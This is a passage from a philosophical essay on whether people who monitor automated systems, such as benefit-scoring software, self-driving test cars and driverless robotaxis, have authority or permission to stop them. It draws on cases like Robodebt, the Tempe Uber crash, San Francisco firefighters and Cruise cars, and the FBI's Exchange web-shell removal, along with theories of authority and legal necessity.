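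When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Tribunal members could override a decision but could not pause or redesign the system, and they had no power to make a finding apply beyond the case before them. They were also not entitled to an explanation of why the department was still using a method they had rejected. The Royal Commission's recommendations dealt mostly with the lack of explanation. It wanted the tribunal to publish significant first-tier decisions, and the agency to have a system for bringing them to its senior lawyers' attention.

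The reasons not to let one tribunal member halt a national scheme are that the member has heard only one person's case, often without lawyers on either side, and that another member may read the law differently. A more modest rule would require an operator that had lost several cases on the same ground to appeal or stop using the method. This rule would have made the question public in 2017 without letting any single member rule on the whole system.

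### When publicity works as a sanction

A defender of observers can reply that the journalist does have power, because bad publicity is a sanction. Bovens partly agrees. He lists journalists among the possible forums and counts having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career collapsed under the bad publicity. If an operator feels obliged to answer the press and fears what it will write, the journalist can complete every step of accountability without a formal position.

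Robodebt continued despite newspaper reports from late 2016 of false debts, a campaign organised by people who had received them, and a Senate committee inquiry in 2017. Publicity can also hurt the people who speak up, as well as the operator. The Royal Commission found that the minister then responsible for Centrelink had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

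Gender Shades worked better, most likely because the companies could lose customers, who could read the error rates and buy from a competitor. People on benefits had no other agency to go to. Private companies can also escape such pressure. Ananny and Crawford note that data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, have withstood calls for openness, partly because people can rarely trace a piece of data back to the firm that first collected it.

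The audience also has to understand the information and be able to act on it. *Does Transparency Improve Governance*, a review of 16 studies, found that transparency programmes are more likely to succeed when the information is clear and matters to citizens, and it recommends giving people a clear course of action. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, argue that openness about algorithms in particular needs a "critical audience" to lead to accountability. One error rate per company meets these conditions well, whereas a thousand pages of logs does not, even if the logs are complete.

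Publicity can also work by bringing in someone with powers the journalist lacks, even if it doesn't shame the agency into changing anything. After the newspaper articles about suspended child benefit in Britain, the National Audit Office opened an investigation, which could obtain HMRC's own figures.

Even successful publicity gives an observer influence, not authority. A damaging article makes it harder for the benefit agency to keep its program running, but it doesn't oblige the agency to stop, and an agency willing to accept the damage may carry on. The evaluator lacks even this influence because her contract forbids her to publish. The influence of outside evaluators over AI companies therefore depends heavily on the terms under which they may release their findings.

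## Whether knowledge or responsibility gives a monitor authority

The evaluator who finds that a change of address triggers suspensions knows something nobody else at the benefit agency does. The duty officer will probably take the blame if the suspensions continue. Knowledge and responsibility each seem a better basis for authority than watching alone, and each supports an argument that monitors have a right to intervene.

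### The argument from knowledge

The first argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The monitor knows best what is wrong with the system.
2. Whoever knows best what is wrong should decide what to do about it.
3. So the monitor may decide what to do about it.

The first premise is true less often than it sounds, because knowledge of a system is usually spread among several people. The evaluator knows how often an address change leads to a suspension, but the duty officer has a better idea of what a night without the program would do to the queue of new claims. Only the claimant knows for certain that she still qualifies. Even an evaluator who has found the exact fault may not know whether the agency should stop the program, release the affected payments by hand or change the scoring rule.

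Even if one monitor knows best about both the fault and the remedy, that knowledge may not give them authority to intervene. The philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, asks such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that anything follows about who should be in charge. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

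His example is a doctor. Patients have good reason to defer to a doctor's knowledge, but her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. A surgeon who correctly diagnoses a stranger on a train does not gain the right to operate on him. The evaluator is in a similar position, since the agency hired her to find problems in its program and did not agree to let her intervene in it.

Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, that the question about bosses sometimes has a satisfactory answer and that some bosses are legitimate. He rejected only the answer "because I know best". Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that this answer, if true, is a good deal better than the majority's answer, "because there are more of us".

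Caplan's reply has some force when the choice is between experts and voters. It is weaker when applied to monitors, because the person they want to overrule doesn't claim authority from a majority. The head of operations can say that the agency appointed her to run the program and that she answers to its board. The evaluator's superior knowledge may show that the agency appointed the wrong person or gave her bad advice, but it doesn't transfer her appointment to the evaluator.

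Estlund rejects the step from expertise to authority because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He holds that a justification of political authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, excluding the crazy and the vicious. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, he argues, that wouldn't justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. This objection is weaker against monitors than against philosopher-kings. If the evaluator can run ten thousand invented claims through the system and anyone else can repeat the test, a manager who still doubts the result is being unreasonable. But even if everyone at the agency agreed that the evaluator was right, it wouldn't follow that she was entitled to give orders.

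In Estlund's theory, knowledge supports authority through procedures. A jury's verdict binds people partly because trials tend to get the facts right, and nobody would owe it much respect if the jurors had tossed a coin. Yet a particular verdict binds even when it is wrong. The jailer may not free a prisoner he believes to be innocent, and neither may a spectator who sat through the whole trial and reasoned better than any of the jurors. The mistaken withdrawal order at the Golden Eagle Mine was binding in the same way.

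An earlier essay by Estlund gives the strongest version of the case for basing authority on knowledge. If some people know what everyone ought to do, that seems a strong reason to give them the power to see it done, though other moral considerations might outweigh it. A monitor's knowledge provides a reason of roughly the same strength. What the duty officer knows is a reason for the agency to change its rule about the stop control, but the rule still applies until the agency changes it.

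### When following a monitor would serve the operator

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is the account of authority most favorable to the argument from knowledge, because it ties authority to the good that obeying would do.

The service conception sets two main conditions for one person to have authority over another. The first, the "normal justification thesis", is that the person subject to the authority would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by following the other's directives than by relying on his own judgement. The second, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons is more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. For example, an aunt might choose better husbands for her nieces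 than they would, but she lacks authority over the choice because it is more important that they make it themselves.

When both conditions hold, the directive replaces the subject's own weighing of those reasons. Traffic law is the standard example. Drivers have a reason to avoid collisions, but they can't each work out which side of the road everyone else will pick. A rule requiring them to drive on the left lets them act on that reason, even if the legislature knows nothing about left and right that drivers don't.

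Raz can therefore answer Estlund's question by saying that you are boss over particular people on a particular matter because they would do better by treating you as one. This authority can be narrow. A monitor might have it over technicians on whether tonight's data feed is corrupt, and on nothing else.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose that the duty officer orders 100 pauses over several years. The program has a fault on 80 of those nights and no fault on the other 20. Had the technicians judged for themselves, they would have stopped the program on 50 of the 80 bad nights and on 5 of the 20 good ones. They would have been right on 65 nights, counting the 50 bad nights when they stopped it and the 15 good nights when they let it run. By obeying her, they are right on 80.

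The technicians make fewer mistakes overall by obeying, but the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Obeying lets them catch 30 faults they would have missed, but it also leads to 15 more needless pauses. If a needless pause does more than twice as much harm as a missed fault, they should trust their own judgement. The duty officer has no special knowledge of that ratio. It depends on how the harm of delaying thousands of payments compares with that of wrongly suspending a few hundred, and on how much anyone should worry about paying people who don't qualify. Sometimes every sensible ratio gives the same answer, for instance when a corrupt file has flagged the entire caseload, and then she comfortably meets the condition.

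An evaluator's expertise in testing software doesn't give her authority when the dispute is about what the program is for. She could have measured exactly how many of Britain's child benefit suspensions were wrong and still know no better than a minister or a claimant how many wrong suspensions are too many. Even if she were unusually wise about fairness, the independence condition would probably deny her authority, because a country's elected representatives should decide how to balance fraud against hardship, not merely receive the best answer from a contractor.

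It isn't always easy to tell whether an objection concerns a fault in the program or its goal. If the law already sets the goal, an expert may be able to tell whether the program breaks the law. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's income averaging were applying the law, not substituting their own welfare policy for the government's. But a monitor who says "the threshold is wrong" may mean that the program departs from the threshold the agency chose, or that the agency chose badly. She has a special ability to detect only the first.

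An operator can examine a monitor's evidence and then decide what to do, rather than simply obeying or ignoring her. Once she shares her results, the operator knows what she knows. A binding directive improves on good advice only if there is no time to pass the knowledge on, the operator can't understand it, or the operator has a motive to disregard it. Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice that its method was unlawful. Such disregard for advice is a better reason to give someone power over an operator than any amount of expertise. A monitor's authority should therefore depend less on how much she knows than on what the operator would do if she only reported it.

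### Darwall's objection

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". Suppose a pensioner would end up richer if she managed her savings as her neighbour, a retired fund manager, told her to. She would be unwise to ignore him, but she doesn't owe him obedience, and he has no standing to call her to account.

The objection comes from Darwall's wider theory of authority. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) describes what he calls second-personal reasons, which exist only because one person is entitled to make a demand of another. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, her pain gives him a reason to move, and any bystander could point that out. When she tells him to get off, she gives him a further reason, which depends on her authority to demand it. Darwall thinks that authority, valid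 demands and accountability depend on one another, and that no fact about what would turn out well can establish any of them unless one is already present.

Raz can answer the pensioner's case. He never treated the normal justification thesis as sufficient for authority, and people are entitled to manage their own savings badly, so she fails the independence condition. A better test is a matter that nobody is entitled to get wrong. Suppose that the hacker who reads the benefit program's logs every night e-mails the technicians each time the program is about to suspend eligible families, and that he has been right every time for two years. The technicians would do better by obeying his e-mails than by using their own judgement, and they aren't entitled to manage other people's benefits badly.

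Even so, it is hard to believe that a technician who deletes one of these e-mails has disobeyed someone with authority over her. She has failed the families, who may have a serious complaint against her, but the hacker can complain only that she was foolish. A defender of Raz could say that the technicians have no safe way of knowing who is writing to them or whether his next message is a trick, and that nobody has authority over people who can't tell that he is reliable. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, finds that Raz's answer to one of Darwall's counterexamples seems to depend on two principles about knowledge. But that defence weakens with every accurate e-mail, while the intuition that the hacker has no authority over the technicians remains as strong as before.

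Darwall seems right on this point, at least if authority includes being entitled to complain of disobedience. His view also changes which of the five observers seem to have a good claim to authority. The claimant knows far less about the program than the evaluator, but she can demand the payment back because it is hers. The evaluator can demand only what her contract entitles her to, and neither of them can demand that the whole program stop.

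### Blame and power in the Tempe crash

The argument from responsibility starts from the position of the person watching.

1. When an automated system fails, people blame its monitor.
2. Blaming someone who had no power to prevent the failure is unfair.
3. So monitors must have the power to prevent failures.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is a federal agency that investigates crashes and does not assign blame for them.

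The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, and it discarded its record of her previous movement each time the classification changed. It could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the car to then delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm or so that the driver could take over, but not to alert the driver when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

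Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. According to the NTSB, her personal phone was streaming a television show the whole way. She looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

This case is an awkward test of the second premise because Vasquez did have power. She could have taken the car out of automatic control at once by touching the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel, or by pushing down a red knob beside her. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to intervene to avoid a collision, so she had both permission and a duty to stop the car.

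Vasquez had no such power over the decisions that made the car so dependent on her. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and the investigators found that it rarely used its in-car video to check whether drivers were watching the road. They named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, they listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

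Prosecutors charged only one of them. Sheila Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, reviewed the case because her counterpart in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber. Her letter stated, without giving reasons, that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

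The two sides never agreed on what she had been looking at. Her lawyers maintained that the television show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial decided between that account and the investigators', or how much of the blame was fairly hers.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

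In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest person, even when that person had only limited control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of how much water was left, and other readings suggested there was too much, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. Elish writes that the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. On her own account of the night,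 the lack of information was more serious. More authority would not have helped operators who didn't know the water level, and they already had enough control over the pumps to override an automatic safety system, which made the accident worse.

Formal authority doesn't guarantee a fair distribution of blame either. A United States aviation regulation that Elish quotes makes the pilot in command both "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. The pilot's formal authority matches that responsibility, but in practice the pilot shares control with software that flies most of the trip and may return control in the middle of an emergency. Elish argues that responsibility has not shifted to reflect this. An operator could exploit such a rule by giving a monitor a stop button that she will almost never be able to use well, then citing the button to blame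 her when something goes wrong.

Elish doesn't claim that blame is always assigned this way, so the first premise of the argument from responsibility describes only a tendency. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that the machine was malfunctioning, and the publicity followed months of inquiry. Elish's subject is public perception of blame, mainly in America, rather than legal liability.

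She discussed the Tempe crash before the investigators had finished their work, when it was still unclear what Vasquez had been looking at. In the light of their report it fits her concept only in part. The driver wasn't powerless, and she neglected a task she could have done. But she was the only person who faced a criminal charge for a crash to which a whole series of company decisions had contributed, and her inattention was of a predictable kind. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber had caught 18 of its drivers breaking its phone policy, and it looked at the videos infrequently. (Experiments on how people supervise algorithms raise the same doubt about relying on a watcher's attention.)

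### Taking away the blame instead

If people blame a monitor who has no power to intervene, they treat her unfairly under the second premise, that nobody should bear blame without power. The operator could fix this by giving her the power, or everyone could stop blaming her. Either remedy satisfies the premise, so the premise alone is no reason to prefer giving her power.

The argument is even weaker if the monitor deserves the blame. Blaming someone for failing to prevent something is fair only if they could have prevented it, so a monitor who deserves the blame already had that power. If she doesn't deserve it, she can object to being blamed. Being blamed doesn't give her any new power in either case.

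A supporter of monitors might answer that taking away the blame leaves nobody responsible and makes the next family or pedestrian no safer. The point about safety is a good one, since relieving the duty officer of blame does nothing for a family without money, whereas a working stop control might. But that argument rests on what the families need, not on what is fair to her, so it would support giving the control to whoever could use it best, who might be someone else. Responsibility can go to the people who did have control. Vasquez could fairly answer for not watching the road, and Uber for turning off the emergency brakes.

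When a monitor is still to blame, she can fairly be held responsible only for what she had the power to control. A driver who can only brake can be held responsible for not braking. If Uber had wanted to hold its driver responsible for the size of the crew as well, it would have had to give her a say in it, or at least a safe way to refuse to drive alone. The argument does not support a general right to redesign the system.

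The power to intervene can also be a burden. Once the duty officer may stop the program, her managers can question her whenever she lets it run on a bad night or stops it on a good one. She may reasonably prefer to have neither the control nor the blame.

### From a duty to act to permission to act

A narrower argument is based on duty rather than blame. It holds that if the monitor must prevent harm, she may do what is necessary to prevent it. Philosophers and logicians often accept a principle of this form. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, it is written O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*), which means that if someone ought to do *p*, they have no obligation to refrain from *p*.

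The principle holds for what a person ought to do all things considered, but not for individual duties, which can conflict. The duty officer, for example, must prevent wrongful suspensions but may not touch the stop control. The principle implies that the agency has given her incoherent instructions, but not which instruction should take priority.

Her duty is to bring about a result, but the permission she wants is for a particular means. A lifeguard's duty to save swimmers doesn't allow him to take any boat on the beach when he could easily swim. If the duty officer can release the payments one by one before morning, her duty gives her no reason to stop the program. If only the stop control would work and the rules don't mention it, the natural reading is that an employer who ordered the result has permitted the necessary means. That reading fails if the rules expressly prohibit using the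 control. She might still be morally justified in breaking the rule if the harm were grave enough, but the justification would then come mainly from the harm, not from her job description.

Even at its most successful the argument yields only a liberty, so a monitor who gets everything it offers still lacks authority.

The duties come from several sources, but in each case whoever created the duty also granted the power to carry it out, by a separate provision. That provision would have been unnecessary if the duty carried the power automatically. Uber assigned Vasquez a duty through its procedures, which also instructed her to take control of the car. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians. Congress required mine inspectors to issue an order when they find an imminent danger, and gave them the power to do so in the same section. The aviation rule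 assigns responsibility and final authority in one sentence.

American courts recognise another source, closer to a hired evaluator's position. The common law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, but someone who takes on a protective task has to do it with reasonable care, even if nobody obliged them to start. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies this to services that protect third parties. A person who performs such a service carelessly can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the victim, or if someone relied on them.

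In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a lighthouse. A barge had run aground after the light went out. The Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to provide a lighthouse there, but once it had done so and sailors relied on it, it had to take care to keep the light working, to notice if it failed, and to repair it or warn people that it was out.

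A monitor can therefore acquire a legal duty simply by taking on the task and letting others depend on her. What she acquires is a duty to be careful with the means she has. An engineer who inspects a lift for a building's owner and misses a frayed cable may have to pay the people it injures, but he had no right to shut the lift if the owner refused. Care required him to find the fault and report it clearly and quickly. Warnings were among the things the Court expected of the Coast Guard, and a warning needs no power over anyone's ship. So a monitor's lack of power changes what her duty demands of her. (The Restatement rule also covers physical harm, so families who have lost only money might get nothing from it.)

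### Authority that nobody has granted

Most of this reasoning supports giving monitors authority, but they have none until somebody confers it. Estlund, the critic of expert rule, offers a possible way around this requirement, which he calls normative consent.

Suppose a man asks his friend to help clean out his garage and work under his direction. The friend owes him for a great deal of recent help and would be wrong to refuse. Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal has no effect here, so the friend has a duty to follow the man's instructions whether or not he agrees to, though the man may not force him. Estlund uses the same idea to explain how a state can have authority over citizens who never consented to it.

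The idea could support a monitor's claim to authority. If the benefit agency would be wrong to deny the duty officer a power to pause the program, then perhaps its refusal is void and she already has the power. Her knowledge and the danger to the families would both help show that the refusal was wrong, so the argument from knowledge would help establish that she actually has authority.

Estlund applies the idea to authority, which only places people under obligations, and not to interference with their bodies or property. If someone wrongly refuses to lend a car, for example, nobody else may drive it. The agency's program and computers are its property, so on this view a wrongful refusal might leave the technicians with a duty to stop the program when the duty officer tells them to, but not permit her to press the control herself.

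The larger obstacle is that the argument works only if the agency would be wrong to refuse this monitor this power. Usually the agency has other acceptable arrangements, such as putting a senior manager on call all night, requiring two signatures for a pause, or letting the auditor halt any rule that fails a test. It does nothing wrong by choosing one of these over another. If it rejects them all, it does act wrongly, but that doesn't settle whether the officer, the manager or the auditor is now in charge, and the technicians can't obey all three. Somebody has to choose, and that choice is the grant of authority that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The exception would be a danger so close that only one person could act in time.

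## When anyone may stop a system in an emergency

If a danger is so close that only one person can act in time, law and ordinary morality both permit her to act, under strict conditions. It hardly matters whether anyone has granted her authority.

### Necessity and the defence of others

Defence of others permits a person to use reasonable force against someone who is attacking a third party or is about to. Necessity permits a person to damage or use somebody else's property, or to break a rule, to prevent a much greater harm. Defence of others depends partly on the attacker being in the wrong, and a machine can't be in the wrong, so anyone who stops one to protect other people is usually relying on necessity.

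In December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop it. The owner sued, saying he could have saved more of his goods. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) the Supreme Court of California held that Geary owed him nothing. The court required clear proof of necessity, but it accepted that irresponsible people would sometimes destroy property needlessly under such a rule.

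Necessity gives a person a claim against interference as well as a liberty to act. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a 1908 Vermont case, a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's servant cast it off, and the storm wrecked it. The court let the family sue, so their liberty to tie up came with a claim against being pushed away. But they had no power to give the servant orders, such as to fetch a rope.

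Someone who is allowed to act in an emergency can still owe compensation for the damage they cause. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's highest court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

Germany's civil code makes a distinction that suits automated systems well. A person who damages the thing causing a danger generally owes its owner nothing, unless he was to blame for the danger. If he damages an uninvolved person's property to escape the danger, that owner can demand compensation.

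Legal systems differ in the details, but for automated systems a reasonable version of the permission has four conditions:

1. Grave harm is imminent, so that waiting would mean losing the chance to prevent it.
2. No milder act would prevent it.
3. Stopping the system is likely to do much less harm than it prevents.
4. Nobody with authority over the system can act in time.

Anyone who stops a system in an emergency should tell the operator at once, explain what they saw, keep the evidence, and hand the system back as soon as someone competent can take over. They may have to pay compensation if they caused the danger or damaged a third party's property.

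On a night with routine problems, the duty officer at the benefit agency can release payments one by one or telephone the head of operations, so she doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose instead that a corrupt file has flagged every family receiving benefits the night before a long holiday weekend. Nobody answers the phone, and at midnight thousands of households will lose their food money. She may then press the stop control, even if the rules forbid it. She still may not rewrite the scoring rule, because that change would outlast the emergency.

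### Whether the right belongs to monitors

Suppose a robot arm in a factory has pinned a worker and keeps pressing. The person assigned to monitor the line is at lunch, but a delivery driver is standing next to the emergency stop button. Nobody would want the driver to wait for the monitor. The driver may press the button because the worker is in danger and the driver can end that danger, and the same permission extends to anyone else present who can stop the arm.

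Monitoring helps because it supplies evidence. The driver may not know whether the arm is pinning a person or a test dummy, or whether cutting the power will release the grip or lock it. The monitor probably does, so she will meet the conditions for stopping the system more often than a stranger will. The conditions are the same for both, however, and a stranger who knew as much could also act.

The driver's permission to press the button is no weaker because preventing this harm is the monitor's job. That job may well require the monitor to press it, whereas the law in many places would let the driver walk past. But it can also narrow her own permission. A monitor often has a direct line to somebody with authority over the system, and if that person can act in time, she does not meet the fourth condition, though a stranger without the number still might.

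### The fire crews and the Cruise car

San Francisco's firefighters faced this question with driverless cars. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, let Cruise charge for rides in 30 driverless cars, at night and outside the city centre. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was also running driverless cars in the city.

One night in January 2023 a Cruise car rolled into the scene of a fire on Hayes Street. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, quotes the firefighter's report: he yelled at the car twice, banged on its hood with his fist, and then smashed a window, at which point it stopped. The city described the incident to the CPUC within days, in SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a letter from its transport agency. According to the letter, the crew couldn't keep the car off their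 hoses until they broke the glass. (The letter dates the incident to 21 January, the firefighter's report to the 22nd.)

The firefighter seems to have met all four conditions. According to the SFMTA letter, a car that drives over a hose in use can seriously injure the people holding it, and California law forbids doing so. He had already tried shouting and banging, and a broken window is a lesser harm than a broken leg. Necessity has never required the harm to be certain, and here it wasn't. Seven months earlier, another Cruise car had driven over charged hoses at 10 to 15 miles an hour and hurt nobody.

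The fourth condition depends on how quickly Cruise's remote staff could have moved the car. The San Francisco Fire Department's incident log, the *Unusual Occurrence* reports, gives some idea. On 24 January a Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, and after an officer reached the company through the car's intercom, it took another five minutes to move. In April a crew put chocks under the front tyre of a Cruise car that was edging towards a burning building, and remote staff then needed eight to ten minutes to back it out. Using chocks is milder than breaking glass, so a crew with a set in reach should try them first.

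Firefighters aren't quite "anyone", because they are public officers in charge of the scene. But a neighbour helping to drag the hose could have broken the window for the same reason. Cruise's remote staff were assigned to watch the car, and they did not stop it.

### From one car to the fleet

A fire may justify stopping a car, but that permission is narrow. On 29 April 2023 a Waymo car with a sleeping passenger was blocking a narrow street. The crew woke the passenger, and after he left, a firefighter got into the driver's seat. A Waymo representative told the crew over the audio link that they were not allowed to move the car. There was no fire and nobody was hurt, so the crew could not invoke necessity to override that instruction. On 7 June a Waymo car sat in front of a fire station for more than eight minutes while the crew inside needed to take the engine to a medical call. Pushing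 that car aside would have been much easier to justify.

The approved ways of stopping a car did not always work. On 31 May an officer, as instructed, moved a sensor on the side of a Cruise car. The car paused, showed a message that it had reported a collision, and then crept to within 18 inches of a fire engine.

By April, officers were calling the incidents a daily problem in notes attached to the log, and one proposed a formal letter asking the state to end the programme. The officers could not end it themselves because, as Mission Local explains, California regulates driverless cars at state level. The city's supervisors conceded that local government had little say over permits.

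On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo expand (Fortune, 2023). San Francisco asked for a rehearing, objecting that the commission had evidence of more than 50 occasions on which driverless cars had impeded emergency crews, but had imposed no conditions on Cruise to prevent more (SFCTA, 2023).

The log was better evidence of particular dangers than of how dangerous the cars were overall. Fifty incidents might be many or few, depending on how far the cars had driven and how often human drivers get in the way of fire engines. The city couldn't work out a rate because both companies had asked the CPUC to keep their mileage confidential. That was a reason to require the data, as the city had requested in January, rather than to expand without it.

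A week after the vote, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the car's passenger. Cruise said its car had entered the junction on a green light. Hetzner (2023) reports in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets* that Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in the city.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits, stopped the driverless cars altogether in October, for a different reason. On 2 October another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the footage Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop. Officials learned from another agency that the car had moved again, and received the full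 video on 13 October.

The order of 24 October took effect at once. Cruise had 60 days to demand a hearing, but asking for one would not lift the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites as grounds that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV's power over the whole driverless fleet came from regulations and did not depend on having watched any of the cars. Fire crews, who had watched dozens, could stop only the car in front of them.

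### Traffic cones

Members of an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel also stopped driverless cars in San Francisco. They put a traffic cone on the hood of an empty car, which immobilised it until someone removed the cone. KQED, a local broadcaster, reported that the group did this dozens of times over a few months to protest against the companies' use of the city.

These stops don't meet the conditions. The car with the cone on it wasn't about to hit anyone, and the protesters chose it because it was empty and within reach. A stopped car can also block a bus or a fire engine, which was already the city's main complaint about the cars.

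The protesters could reply that the proper channels had failed, since the state had heard the evidence and was expanding the service anyway. That is a serious complaint about the CPUC, but it doesn't meet the fourth condition, which requires that the authority be unable to act in time. The CPUC had considered the matter and disagreed. If the protest was justified, it was justified as civil disobedience, which means breaking the law to change a policy. That justification doesn't depend on danger from the particular car, and it usually requires protesters to act openly and accept the penalty, which people in masks do not.

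### California's AB 1777

California has since given emergency officials a formal power to move driverless cars. The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, AB 1777, called it a direct response to events in San Francisco, including cars that got in the way of firefighting. Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which marks out an area. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters. Companies must also keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link.

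The firefighter on Hayes Street had a liberty to break a window. An official who sends a geofencing message exercises a power, because the company must obey the message. The power is limited to an area and an emergency, and it belongs to the office, so a passer-by who sees the same car heading for the same hose can't use it.

Two minutes is faster than in 2023, when crews often waited five or more, but it is still slow for a car already rolling towards a hose, so firefighters may still have to break windows. Enforcement also looks weak. Police can issue notices of noncompliance, but Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the law sets no specific penalty for a company that receives them and lets the DMV decide how they affect permits.

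There seems to be no published example yet of an official using the geofencing power. On the day the power took effect, a legislative committee heard a bill that would add rules on remote staff, local technicians and emergency response. *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, describes the bill.

### Repairing other people's computers

Stopping a car at a fire takes seconds and changes little, so it is easier to justify than repairing a stranger's computer without being asked, even when the repair is plainly a good one.

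Early in 2021 hackers broke into thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, which organisations use for e-mail. They left behind web shells, code that let them return and control the machines. Microsoft disclosed the attack on 2 March, and both the company and the government published tools and advice. Hundreds of web shells remained on American servers at the end of the month. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reported that in April the FBI deleted one hacking group's web shells without the owners' consent or prior notice to them.

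Necessity would not have justified the FBI in deleting the hackers' web shells from other people's servers without a warrant. The danger was serious, but it had lasted for weeks, which left time to find someone with authority to decide. The FBI went to a judge and received limited permission, according to the warrant papers attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021). It had 14 days to copy and delete the web shells at listed locations, but it could not copy anything else or alter how the servers worked. It had already tested the delete command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. It could delay notifying owners for up to 30 days, on the ground that early notice might alert the hackers.

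The Justice Department (2021) said that the FBI had not patched any server or looked for other malicious software during the operation, so a hacker could have come back through the original flaw. A patch would have protected the owners better, but it would also have meant redesigning someone else's system and risking breaking software that the FBI knew little about.

A private engineer who discovered the same web shells would have had much of the FBI's evidence but not its permission to act. She could have used milder means, such as warning the owners, Microsoft or the FBI. She would also have struggled to meet the third condition, because it is hard to tell from outside a network whether a server runs a hospital's e-mail and what a mistaken command would do to it.

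The judge approved the operation, but the owners had no chance to object beforehand. The warrant also relied on a rule about searching computers and seizing evidence, so the FBI got permission for what was in effect a repair by treating the web shells as evidence to copy and remove. Someone could welcome the result and still think a legislature should decide when the government may repair private computers.

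### The unilateralist's curse

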